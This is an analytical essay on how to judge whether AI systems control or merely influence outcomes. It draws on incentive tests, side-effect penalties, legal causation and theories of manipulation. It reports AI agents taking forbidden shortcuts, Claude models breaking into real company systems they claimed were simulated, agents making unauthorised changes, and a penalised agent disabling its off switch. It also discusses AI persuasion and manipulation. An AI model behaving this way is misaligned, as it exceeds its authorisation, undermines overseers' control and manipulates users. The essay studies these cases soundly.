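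The plane bomber is a problem for anyone who thinks control requires an aim. He does not adjust his plans to make sure that passengers die, and if they all missed the flight he would not go looking for them. In that sense he is not steering towards their deaths. But he knows the bomb will kill them, and he could keep them alive by not planting it, so it would be strange to say that he only influenced whether they lived. An aim may explain how someone controls an outcome, but it may not be necessary for control.

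### Inferring aims from behaviour

The definition of intention depends on what the agent believes and values, which is hard to observe in an AI system. So Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the system changes what it does. The definition and the test agree if the system would respond optimally to every such guarantee and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

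Researchers applied the test to an AI that played CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the far end of each level. When they put the coin directly in front of the AI, it still went on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its aim. An AI trained with coins in varied places did change course.

By this test, very simple systems can also have intentions. A heater with a thermostat switches off if another source keeps the room warm, so the test counts it as having intended to warm the room. This may be acceptable for measuring control, but it is a weak sense of "intention".

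Language models raise a different problem, because telling a model that an outcome is guaranteed may also give it new information about the request. In one test by Ward and colleagues, a user asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it, but the extra sentence may simply have revealed what the instructions were for.

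Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) compared situations more systematically in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud credits without approval. They varied whether the rules allowed the shortcut, whether it helped with the task and whether the official procedure worked. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those.

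When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it in about 8% of runs if it was useful and about 0.5% if it was useless. Making the shortcut useless therefore removed nearly all of the behaviour, as an incentive analysis would predict. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate of forbidden shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37. Telling the models that the task was critical had no effect on the rate.

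These results are good evidence that usefulness affects what the models do. They do not show what the models' ultimate goals are, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge. A model might take a shortcut just to finish its current task.

Any account that relies on a model's own view of the world also needs evidence that the model has one. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. They found it useful to describe highly capable models in terms of beliefs.

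### Incentives without control

An incentive gives a system a reason to influence something, but the system may not act on it. In the shortcut experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut, even when it was the only way to finish the task. On one blocked task, GPT-5.5 reported the problem and left the work incomplete. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) also separates describing an incentive from measuring whether it changes behaviour, and notes that an incentive has no effect if it plays no part in the agent's decision.

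An incentive also does not show that the system will succeed. If favourable advice raised the approval rate only from 50% to 51%, an assistant rewarded for approvals would still have an incentive to influence the manager. Everitt and colleagues note that their diagrams cannot be used to compare the strength of different incentives. Someone would still need to measure what happens when the assistant's advice changes to find out how much control it has.

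### Targets that a model said were simulated

In 2026, several Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In July, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wrote that the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In September, it published a longer account of four incidents and withdrew part of that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

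Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, while Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. To find out how these beliefs had affected the models' actions, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original records, changed the evidence they saw and compared what they did next.

At one point, stronger evidence that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said they might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, about the same as before. It abandoned its original route in every run only when a message stated outright that it had reached the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission instead. It continued to interact with the company's system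 in about 69% of runs with the original evidence, 67% with extra evidence that the company was real, and 23% with a notice denying access. It stopped completely when the operator directly prohibited the interaction.

Whether an agent controls an outcome that it believes is not real depends on how we describe the outcome. Suppose a model tries to get into a particular machine, keeps changing its approach until it succeeds, and would stop if it already had access. It is aiming to get into that machine and exercises control over whether it does, even if it thinks the machine is simulated. But if we describe the outcome as "the model gets into a real company's machine", a model that sincerely believed the machine was simulated was not aiming at that outcome, because it would have done the same if the machine had been a copy.

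Courts have dealt with similar mistakes. In *Ranson v. Kitner* (1889), hunters in Illinois shot a dog they had mistaken for a wolf and had to pay its owner, although they had acted in good faith. In *R v Smith* (1974), an English tenant tore out panels he had installed in his flat, not knowing that they now belonged to the landlord. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for criminal damage because he had not intended to damage someone else's property. Despite their mistakes, the hunters and the tenant controlled what happened to the dog and the panels, and the mistakes were relevant only to their liability.

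By the same reasoning, Mythos 5 had control over its break-in even if its belief was sincere. How much the belief would excuse the model is a separate question. Anthropic's experiments make it a doubtful excuse, because strong evidence against the belief changed what the model said much more than what it did.

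## Compared with what: baselines and measures of impact

The contract examples so far have mostly compared the manager's 90% approval rate after a recommendation to approve with the 20% rate after a recommendation to reject. Suppose the manager would approve 85% of the same contracts with no recommendation. Suppose also that if the company had never bought the assistant, a junior lawyer would have written a note on each contract, and the manager would have approved 88%.

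| Baseline | Approvals out of 100 | Difference the assistant makes | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant recommends rejection | 20 | 70 | 0.78 |
| Assistant recommends nothing | 85 | 5 | 0.06 |
| Company never buys the assistant | 88 | 2 | 0.02 |

All three rows can be true at once. The first matters to someone worried that the company could alter decisions by changing a setting, and the third to someone assessing whether the purchase changed anything. A claim that an AI controls or affects something is incomplete without the alternative it is being compared with.

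### Penalties for changing the world

Between 2018 and 2020, AI researchers had to choose baselines explicitly because they were trying to build agents that avoid side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent to cross a room without breaking a vase, even if nobody had told it that vases matter. At each step the agent's score is

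task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state),

where d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline and β sets how much that counts. Walking round the vase takes only slightly longer, so the penalty should outweigh the time saved by breaking it. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and there the reward should outweigh the penalty.

One simple choice for d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. But nobody can unbreak a vase, so an agent that breaks one gets the maximum penalty, and breaking a hundred costs no more. Relative reachability instead looks at every state the agent could have reached from the baseline:

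d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0).

In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it cannot. Another version discounts states that take longer to reach. Suppose a room has two vases and the state records only which are whole. There are four states, and the agent can reach all of them while both vases are whole. After it breaks one, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4. After it breaks both, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 3/4.

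The penalty grows with the damage, but not in proportion. In a room with ten vases, breaking one gives a penalty of 0.5 and breaking all ten gives 0.999. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which would require someone to supply the weights.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, looks at what the agent could achieve. It gives the agent a set of extra goals and measures how an act would change its ability to pursue them:

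penalty = sum over goals i of |Qᵢ(act) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|.

Here Qᵢ(act) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took that act now and pursued goal i from then on. Suppose the agent could earn 10 on one goal and 6 on another after doing nothing, but 4 and 7 after breaking a vase. The penalty is the sum of the sizes of the two changes, 6 + 1 = 7. Dividing by 16, the total after doing nothing, gives 0.44, which doesn't depend on the units of reward.

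Turner and colleagues chose the extra goals at random, and in their small grid worlds as few as five made the agent cautious. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. Disabling an off switch counts as a gain because the agent keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. When the penalty covered only losses, the agent disabled the switch.

### A vase on a conveyor belt

Both measures need a baseline, and researchers have compared three:

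- Starting state: the world as it was when the agent began.
- Never acting: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning.
- Not acting at this step: the world as it would be if the agent had done everything it did until now, and then nothing. Researchers call this stepwise inaction.

Suppose a vase is on a conveyor belt that will carry it over the edge, and an agent has a job elsewhere in the room. If impact is measured against the starting state, the broken vase counts as a change, so the agent is penalized even though the belt did the damage. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the vase off the belt. That seems desirable for a vase, so Krakovna and colleagues used a dish of sushi on its way to a hungry customer. The agent took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it, a fault they call interference.

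An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference. Adding a safety penalty, either relative reachability or attainable utility, measured from the starting state lowered the score to 0.

Comparing with never acting removes this fault, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates another. Suppose the agent earns 50 points for rescuing the vase, then loses one point for each of the 20 remaining steps in which the world differs from the baseline. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a difference. The agent therefore loses only four points if it puts the vase back on the belt straight after collecting its reward, because the vase breaks four steps later, but 20 points if it leaves the vase safe.

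| Baseline | Rescues the vase and leaves it safe | Rescues the vase and puts it back |
|---|---|---|
| Never acting | 50 − 20 = 30 | 50 − 4 = 46 |
| Not acting at this step | 50 − 1 = 49 | 50 − 2 = 48 |

Undoing a good result to get back to the baseline is called offsetting. In the experiment, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on this task, and one with a discounted relative reachability penalty scored 0. The undiscounted version that penalized only losses of reachability did not cause offsetting, because the agent could always put the vase back, so taking it off incurred no penalty. *Low impact* describes a larger hypothetical case of offsetting, in which an AI cures cancer and then keeps the annual death rate where it was.

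The third baseline penalizes the agent one point for each act that changes what happens to the vase, so putting the vase back on the belt adds a second point to the penalty and gains the agent nothing. The agent has to look ahead for this to work, because the vase is still whole just after the agent puts it on the belt. It must compare what would happen next if it did nothing more with what would have happened if it had left the vase alone.

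Comparing an action with doing nothing at that step can also hide the action's side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing at this step, the car would crash, so spilling coffee on the seats doesn't count as an impact when compared with the wreck. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but they note that such a default is hard to define for every task.

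Comparison with doing nothing also fails when a second system would take over. *Low impact* describes two AIs with the same task, each of which would do all the work if the other stopped. As with the two fires, removing either one would change almost nothing. Each AI therefore calculates that its own impact is close to zero, although together they may change a great deal.

Judgments about control also depend on the baseline. Ten steps after the rescue, the vase is intact because of the agent if we compare with the agent never acting, but the agent is no longer doing anything to it if we compare with not acting at this step. The agent could still put the vase back on the belt, so it has control over the vase but isn't currently exercising it.

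### The butterfly problem

A penalty also needs a way to count differences, and over a long enough time nearly everything differs. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small disturbances grow. Suppose boiling a kettle displaces some air by a thousandth of a millimetre, and this displacement doubles every two days. After 80 days it has doubled 40 times and reached about 1,100 kilometres. Storms form in different places than they would have otherwise, people change their travel plans, and eventually different children are born.

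If the measure counts all these details, every act again gets about the same score. *Low impact* points out that since the air will end up somewhere else anyway, the agent might as well put it where it wants, and deliberately causing a hurricane adds nothing to the score. The measure no longer distinguishes between contributing to a storm by accident and steering one.

The usual remedy is to describe the world coarsely and compare forecasts. *The mathematics of reduced impact* proposes estimating the probability of each outcome with the AI on and with it off, then taking the difference between the two estimates. If a hurricane has a 5% chance of hitting a city next September whether or not someone boils a kettle, the kettle's impact is zero, even if it actually moves the storm. An AI that could steer the storm and raised the chance to 95% would have an impact of 90 percentage points.

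*Low impact* asks whether a low-impact agent could release poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. Including the number of poisonings in the description of the world would deal with that case, because the agent can foresee the total without knowing the names, but someone has to think of including it. *The mathematics of reduced impact* acknowledges that a coarse description may group worlds that people consider very different, or separate worlds they consider nearly the same.

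A reply to *The mathematics of reduced impact* objects that an AI with such a penalty would use enormous resources to cancel out butterfly effects and force the world back onto its expected path, which would be another case of offsetting. The objection is weaker if the penalty compares forecasts, because effects that nobody can foresee don't change the forecasts and so give the AI nothing to cancel. But a very capable AI would foresee more of these effects.

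### How the description changes the verdict

Coarse descriptions can hide effects that matter. Suppose a city's traffic system moves lorries from one district to another, and annual road deaths go from five in each district to one in the first and nine in the second. The total is still ten, so a measure based only on the total would show no impact.

Whether an AI system controls an outcome or only influences it can also depend on which variable is used to describe the outcome. Suppose a contract has a serious flaw. The manager always sends it back to the supplier if the assistant suggests a correction, and always rejects it otherwise. Suppliers accept 60% of corrections, and the company then signs. The assistant therefore controls whether the manager sends the contract back, but only influences whether the company signs it.

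| Outcome | If the assistant suggests a correction | If it suggests nothing | The assistant's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company signs today | 0% | 0% | None |
| Company signs eventually | 60% | 0% | Influence, and the power to prevent |
| Manager rejects the contract outright | 0% | 100% | Control |

The assistant's options are the same in every row. Someone could play down its role by reporting the first row or exaggerate it by reporting the third.

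Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system counts as the source of its actions only relative to a chosen set of causal variables. In the contract case, the recommendation seems to start with the assistant if the causal model leaves out the company's settings, but the assistant may look more like a channel for the company's decision if the settings are included. They leave open how to choose the variables, but mention predictive power as one possible test.

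Some descriptions are preferable because they predict better. The manager in the earlier example follows the assistant's advice on half of all contracts and does the opposite on the rest. If the manager reverses the advice only on property leases, a model that includes the type of contract predicts every decision, while one that omits it can't predict any. The more detailed description is then better, whatever anyone hopes to find. An assistant that knew about the leases could get any contract approved.

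Predictive power alone can't settle what a model should track. A model that also tracked the manager's pen strokes would predict more, but nobody would want it. The choice has to depend partly on what people care about. *Low impact* describes this as a serious difficulty, because low impact was attractive partly for seeming simpler to specify than a full list of bad effects. The difficulty remains even with Turner and colleagues' random goals, because those goals were defined over grid worlds that a programmer had already described in terms of things like crates, vases and people.

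### Later work and the authorised baseline

Researchers still use these measures. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the third baseline for the reasons the vase example illustrates. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) objects that the measures work only in simple settings such as grid worlds, because they require an agent to observe its whole environment.

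Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, addresses that objection by applying attainable utility preservation to the agent's beliefs about the world. This is the fourth of five ranked goals for an agent that people can correct or shut down, below telling the truth and above doing its task. In the single-round version, "inaction" means that the world stays exactly as it was. This would bring back the first fault in the conveyor belt example, where the vase moves even when the agent does nothing.

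Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare the value of what happens with the value if nobody had deployed the agent. Anything below that baseline is harmful, but a robot that knocks over a vase has hardly caused a catastrophe. They therefore add a second reference point, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, such as a city replaced by a random arrangement of its materials. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

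V ≤ baseline − η × (baseline − unrelated value).

In their grid-world example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the unrelated value is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5. This definition gives the agent no reason to put a rescued vase back, because it counts only losses of value and the rescue was a gain. However, it depends on the designer's preferences, which the earlier measures were designed to avoid.

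Tests of office and coding agents have moved further from using inaction as the baseline. Answering an email changes the world compared with doing nothing, but the user asked for that change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore compares what an agent did with what the user had authorised. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a software fault. Four of the eleven models tested sent the reply but also added an unrequested comment to a linked internal ticket. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests for similar behaviour in coding agents, such as finishing a task but deleting unrelated files.

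*Task Success Is Not Enough* found an unauthorised change in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The figure falls to 13.3% if permission to change an item covers any other change to the same item, and to 7.6% if only changes visible to outsiders count. Three annotators who judged whether 106 changes were authorised reached no clear majority on 28, though they agreed with the benchmark on 72 of the other 78. An authorised baseline is useful for judging whether an agent exceeded its instructions, but it can't measure the agent's total effect, because an agent that followed an authorised order to shut a factory would score zero.

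### What the defendant should have done

Courts also tend to compare a defendant's conduct with permitted conduct. In *R v Dalloway* (1847), a man was driving a cart with the reins lying loose on the horse's back when a small child ran in front of it and died. The judge told the jury to convict only if the man could have saved the child by using the reins, and the jury acquitted him. The judge applied the but-for test to the man's carelessness rather than to his driving, even though the child would have lived if he had stayed at home.

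German lawyers call this comparison lawful alternative conduct. In 1957 West Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a lorry driver who had left a gap of only 75 centimetres when overtaking a cyclist. The cyclist, who was drunk, fell under the wheels and died. The court held that the driver was not guilty of negligent killing, because the cyclist would very probably have died even if the lorry had kept a proper distance.

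The legal scholar Claus Roxin argued that increasing the risk should be enough to convict the driver. Suppose the cyclist had a 90% chance of dying with the narrow gap and a 60% chance with a proper one. The probability that the narrow gap was necessary for the death is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. That is far too low to prove that the driver's fault caused the death, but on Roxin's view the extra 30 percentage points would support a conviction.

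The driver could also have stayed behind the cyclist, which would have been lawful and saved the man's life. In its comparison, the court instead changed only the part of the driver's conduct that broke the rules. This resembles the third baseline, which keeps everything the agent has already done and changes only the latest step.

German courts take a similar approach to speeding. If a speeding driver had kept to the limit all morning, he would have reached the crossing after the pedestrian had gone. To exclude such coincidences, the courts start the comparison when the dangerous situation arises and ask whether a driver travelling at the limit from that moment could have avoided the collision. The tram driver in *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* benefited from much the same reasoning.

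Suppose an AI assistant recommends a contract to a manager without reading it, and the company loses money. If a careful reading would have led to the same recommendation, the carelessness cost the company nothing. The recommendation may still have determined the manager's decision, since the manager might have rejected the contract if advised to. A court asking about fault would compare what happened with what would have happened after a careful reading, while someone asking who controlled the decision would compare it with what would have happened if the assistant had advised against the contract.

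A defendant can be liable even if acting lawfully would have led to the same outcome. In *R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the British government had detained foreign nationals under an unpublished policy that conflicted with its published one. The UK Supreme Court found that the government would have detained the two claimants even under the published policy. They still won their claim for false imprisonment, but received only nominal damages.

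## When the outcome depends on a person's choice

Suppose two managers each approve 90% of contracts when an AI assistant advises approval and 20% when it advises against it. One reads the assistant's reasons and usually agrees with them. The other has forty contracts to review before lunch and usually clicks the button the assistant has highlighted. The advice changes both managers' approval rates by the same amount, but the assistant seems to have more control over the rushed manager. Medical ethicists faced a similar problem when they asked whether a patient who follows a doctor's advice has really consented.

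### From coercion to persuasion

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, one of the earliest sustained philosophical discussions of manipulation is in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. The book's chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* defines informed consent as a patient's intentional authorisation of a treatment, given with substantial understanding and in "substantial absence of control by others". A doctor's advice nearly always has some influence, so this definition needs a distinction between influence and control.

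Faden and Beauchamp place influences on a scale from controlling to non-controlling:

- Coercion always controls. As Bloche (1996), in *Beyond Autonomy*, sets out their definition, someone must intentionally make a severe threat that is both credible and irresistible.
- Persuasion never controls, because the person freely accepts the persuader's reasons.
- Manipulation is any other intentional influence that works, such as lying or framing information in a certain way. It may or may not control.

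*Autonomy and couples' joint decision-making in healthcare* gives the example of a woman deciding whether to have breast reconstruction. If she has the operation because her partner threatens to leave her, he has coerced her. If he reminds her how much her appearance means to her and she agrees, he has persuaded her. If he lied to her about the risks, that would be manipulation.

Even threats can be hard to place on the scale. Bloche considers a doctor who will keep treating a woman with HIV only if she agrees not to have children. Whether she can resist the threat depends on how much she wants a child and whether she could get care elsewhere.

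On this account, only people's intentional acts can control someone. Suppose a doctor accurately tells a cancer patient that only a disfiguring operation would improve her chances of survival. The danger is credible and perhaps irresistible, but nobody is threatening her. Bloche points out that if illness could coerce, seriously ill patients could rarely consent to anything. He thinks requiring intention makes sense for people who want to change how doctors behave, but may not suit other purposes. The requirement would be awkward for AI, because a system without intentions could never control anyone, however strongly it affected them. One substitute would be the behavioural test that Ward and colleagues propose, which is whether the system would act differently if the person's decision were guaranteed.

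The claim that persuasion never controls also depends on what counts as persuasion. Fleisje (2023), in *Paternalistic persuasion*, describes a patient who wanted a general anaesthetic for a kidney stone operation because he dreaded being awake and the needle used for a spinal block. The doctor kept giving him reasons to have the spinal block until he hesitantly agreed, though he apparently still preferred the general anaesthetic. Fleisje would say that the doctor persuaded the patient without convincing him. Faden and Beauchamp use "persuasion" for what Fleisje calls convincing, so they could reply that the doctor did not persuade him in their sense. But the case shows that someone can wear a person down using only reasons, and a chatbot can repeat its reasons for as long as the user keeps reading.

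### Easy to resist

Faden and Beauchamp defined full control but did not define substantial non-control, the weaker condition that most everyday influences would have to meet. *Salvaging the concept of nudge* (Saghai, 2013) proposes a definition to establish when a nudge leaves people free to choose. A nudge makes a choice more likely without removing any options, for instance by putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. Under this definition, A's influence on B is substantially non-controlling when B could easily avoid doing what A wants if B did not want to do it.

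Saghai gives three conditions for being able to resist easily:

1. B has the capacity to become aware of the pressure.
2. B has the capacity to hold back from doing what the pressure inclines B to do.
3. Neither the influence nor the circumstances make it much harder for B to use those capacities.

Time pressure, stress, tiredness, distraction and deference to authority can all undermine the third condition. So the manager with forty contracts may not be able to easily resist the highlighted button, even though the other manager can.

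In one of Saghai's examples, a television advertisement for a medicine lists the side effects in a monotonous voice over pictures of butterflies and happy people. A viewer can resist by concentrating on the voice, but not easily. By contrast, Saghai thinks students could easily resist a Montana campaign that accurately stated that 81% of the state's college students had four or fewer drinks a week. If the campaign had inflated the figure, they could not have resisted it as easily, because they would have expected the university to tell the truth.

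When an influence affects a whole group, Saghai asks whether the average member could easily resist it. Mathematicians, for example, might easily resist misleading statistics that would fool most people.

The table applies part of his classification to the contract.

| Type of influence | Degree of control | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a choice | Full | Delete the supplier's offer so that the manager cannot accept it |
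| Coercion | Full | Threaten to reveal the manager's medical records unless the manager signs |
| Behavioural prod | Substantial | Falsely mark the contract as approved by the legal department |
| Nudge | Substantially non-controlling | Put the "approve" button first |
| Rational persuasion | None | Compare prices accurately, so that the manager sees that the offer is good |

Saghai's definition is harder to apply when the person has no opinion beforehand. A manager opening a new contract may have no view about whether to sign it, so it is unclear what not wanting to sign would mean. Saghai originally answered that his test does not apply to influences that create a preference from nothing, and that they fall somewhere between the two ends of the scale. The test therefore leaves out many decisions people might use a chatbot for, such as choosing between two pension funds they have never heard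 of.

### Big Macs and asparagus

In *Why couldn't I be nudged to dislike a Big Mac?*, Bovens questions the words "if B did not want to do it" in Saghai's definition. Someone who wants a Pepsi instead of a Coke can simply have one, so Bovens takes the phrase to be about people who wish they did not want something but cannot resist wanting it. He imagines parents who used to hit their children in anger. After a campaign against child abuse, they say they could no longer do it even if they wanted to. Under Saghai's definition, the campaign has controlled them, but Bovens does not see how it has failed to respect their freedom of choice.

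Bovens suspects that what matters is how the change came about. People who eat in the cafeteria come to appreciate healthy food partly through their own choices. If a government hid subliminal images in films to change people's eating habits, the viewers would have no part in the change. Bovens thinks people could still object even if the government published a list of the images and they could find out about the pressure.

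Saghai and Bovens also disagree about deception. In one experiment, researchers falsely suggested to participants that they had loved asparagus the first time they tried it as children. Participants later reported liking asparagus more. Saghai counts this as substantially controlling. Bovens objects that the participants could easily notice the pressure, since the researchers were telling them that they used to like asparagus. They could not easily notice that the claim was false, but Saghai's first condition requires only awareness of the pressure. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin similarly objected that a lie does not weaken people's capacity to resist, though it may stop them from using that capacity.

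In *The concept of nudge and its moral significance*, Saghai accepts Dworkin's distinction but rewrites his definition. Under his version, an influence is substantially non-controlling if B, the person influenced, can easily resist it, which requires that nothing weakens B's capacities to resist or makes them much harder to use. A lie can therefore be controlling even if it leaves those capacities intact, provided it makes them much harder to use. Whether a particular lie does this is an empirical question. Saghai replies to Bovens that the participants thought the study was about food preferences and personality, so they had no reason to suspect that anyone was trying to change their tastes.

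Saghai also says that a controlling influence is not necessarily wrong. The campaign against child abuse could therefore control parents and still be justified. This answers only part of the objection, because Bovens doubted that the campaign had reduced the parents' freedom of choice at all.

*When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* tests whether a doctor illegitimately controls a patient's decision or only assists it, rather than whether the patient can easily resist the doctor's influence. Under this test, a doctor may even push a patient into considering relevant evidence. This avoids some of the problems with helpful pressure, but it has the same drawback as Lorini and Sartor's definition of control, because people who disagree about what is legitimate would also disagree about who controlled the decision.

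### Resisting without noticing

De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, reject Saghai's first condition. They imagine a company whose chief executive has the cafeteria put unhealthy snacks at eye level to sell more of them. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years, easily resists the nudge and chooses something healthier. He does so without knowing that the position of food affects what people choose, and he could not easily have found out that anyone had arranged it to influence people's choices. His colleague Liliana is tempted, but reminds herself of her diet and moves on. Similarly, a voter with firm views on tax might be unmoved by a chatbot's hidden campaign without ever detecting it.

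De Marco and Douglas also doubt that being open about an influence always makes it easier to resist. If an employer enrols its staff in a pension scheme by default and explains why, the staff may take the default as a recommendation and become less likely to opt out.

With chatbots, however, openness does seem to help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) had each participant discuss one of 60 British policy positions with a chatbot. The positions were chosen because AI had been particularly persuasive about them in an earlier study. Some participants first saw a card that disclosed that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and gave its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on all 60 positions. These estimates partly pool the results across positions, so they are weaker evidence than 60 independent results would be. A label had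 only a small effect.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a more general warning that people can instruct AI systems to persuade, and that the systems may then give biased or selective information. Its two studies, with 3,208 participants in total, found that such warnings could help protect people. Jacob shows that people can resist an influence without being aware of it, but these experiments suggest that awareness often makes resistance easier.

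### Definitions written for AI

Definitions of manipulation for AI systems draw on some of the same ideas. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four features that a definition might include:

- Incentive: influencing the person would increase the system's reward during training.
- Intent: the system behaves as though it has reasoned or planned how the influence would serve an objective.
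- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Incentive, intent, covertness and harm do not require control. A system can have an incentive to influence someone without acting on it, or intend to influence them and fail. Covertness comes closest to requiring control, because people may be unable to resist influence they do not notice, but Jacob resisted without noticing. Harm concerns how the person ends up, and a very small influence can sometimes do serious harm.

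An AI system can have all four features of manipulation and still have little control over the outcome. Suppose a chatbot gets a reward for each sale and plans a hidden sales pitch. The pitch raises the chance that a customer buys from 50% to 51%, and the extra customers regret their purchases. The chatbot meets the conditions for manipulation with those customers, but it has very little control over whether any particular customer buys. A regulator might still want to forbid the pitch, because waiting until the chatbot became good at manipulation would protect customers poorly. But if a definition of manipulation covers this pitch, it has to allow that some people who heard the pitch kept control of their decision.

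Leaving out covertness and harm would make the definition of manipulation much too broad. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn, even if the students had asked for that.

But requiring covertness excludes some controlling influences. A betting app might openly explain how it keeps tired people playing at three in the morning, and a user who understands the explanation may still find the app very hard to put down. Carroll and colleagues consider a person coerced, rather than manipulated, if they are aware of an influence but do not agree to it. If coercion requires a threat, as in Faden and Beauchamp's definition, the app's influence is neither manipulation nor coercion.

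### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act includes a legal test for manipulation. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems and uses that meet all of these conditions:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
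- As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

Article 5's condition about impairing decisions resembles Saghai's third condition, because both concern effects on a person's ability to choose. Its condition about what the person would otherwise have decided is a but-for test. Article 5 does not require that the influence would have worked in other circumstances, or that the system could also have led the person to the opposite decision. It therefore requires more than influence but less than the stronger kinds of control. The chatbot that talks the pensioner into a fraudulent investment could break the rule even if a call from his daughter would have stopped him.

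Read literally, the but-for condition has trouble with overdetermination. If a friend had persuaded the pensioner to make the same investment that morning, he would have made it even without the chatbot's lie.

Article 5 can apply even when a technique is not hidden, since the Act's introductory text also mentions techniques that people are aware of but cannot "control or resist". The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which they describe as open about its aims, based on relevant and accurate information, and supportive of people's free choice. They also say that a system may fall under the ban if it has learned manipulative techniques that nobody intended it to use. This avoids part of the difficulty with Faden and Beauchamp's rule that only intentional acts can control someone.

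### How far AI moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. A comparison group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

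The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy positions, were paid to research them in advance, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Further points by which AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
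| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

In a second study, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI did. But when the researchers made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one, its lead disappeared. In the first study, its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once.

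Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information quickly. The extra information could have worked because longer replies contain more good reasons, or because nobody can check so many claims in a few minutes, and the change in ratings would be the same in both cases. The first explanation fits persuasion in Faden and Beauchamp's sense. Under the second, Saghai might say that the AI had made itself hard to resist.

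A covert attempt to change people's opinions can also have a smaller effect than an open one. Suppose one chatbot spends weeks slipping arguments for a policy into conversations about other things, and moves its users' opinions by 1 point on average. Another tells people that it is trying to change their minds, and moves them by 20 points in a single conversation. A definition based on covertness would identify the first chatbot, while one based on the size of the effect would identify the second.

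### What an average leaves open

An average effect of 13 points does not show how far the AI moved any one person. All of these would produce it:

- Everyone moves 13 points towards the AI's position.
- Thirteen people in 100 move the full 100 points, and the other 87 don't move.
- Forty people in 100 move 50 points towards the AI's position, 14 move 50 points away from it, and 46 don't move.

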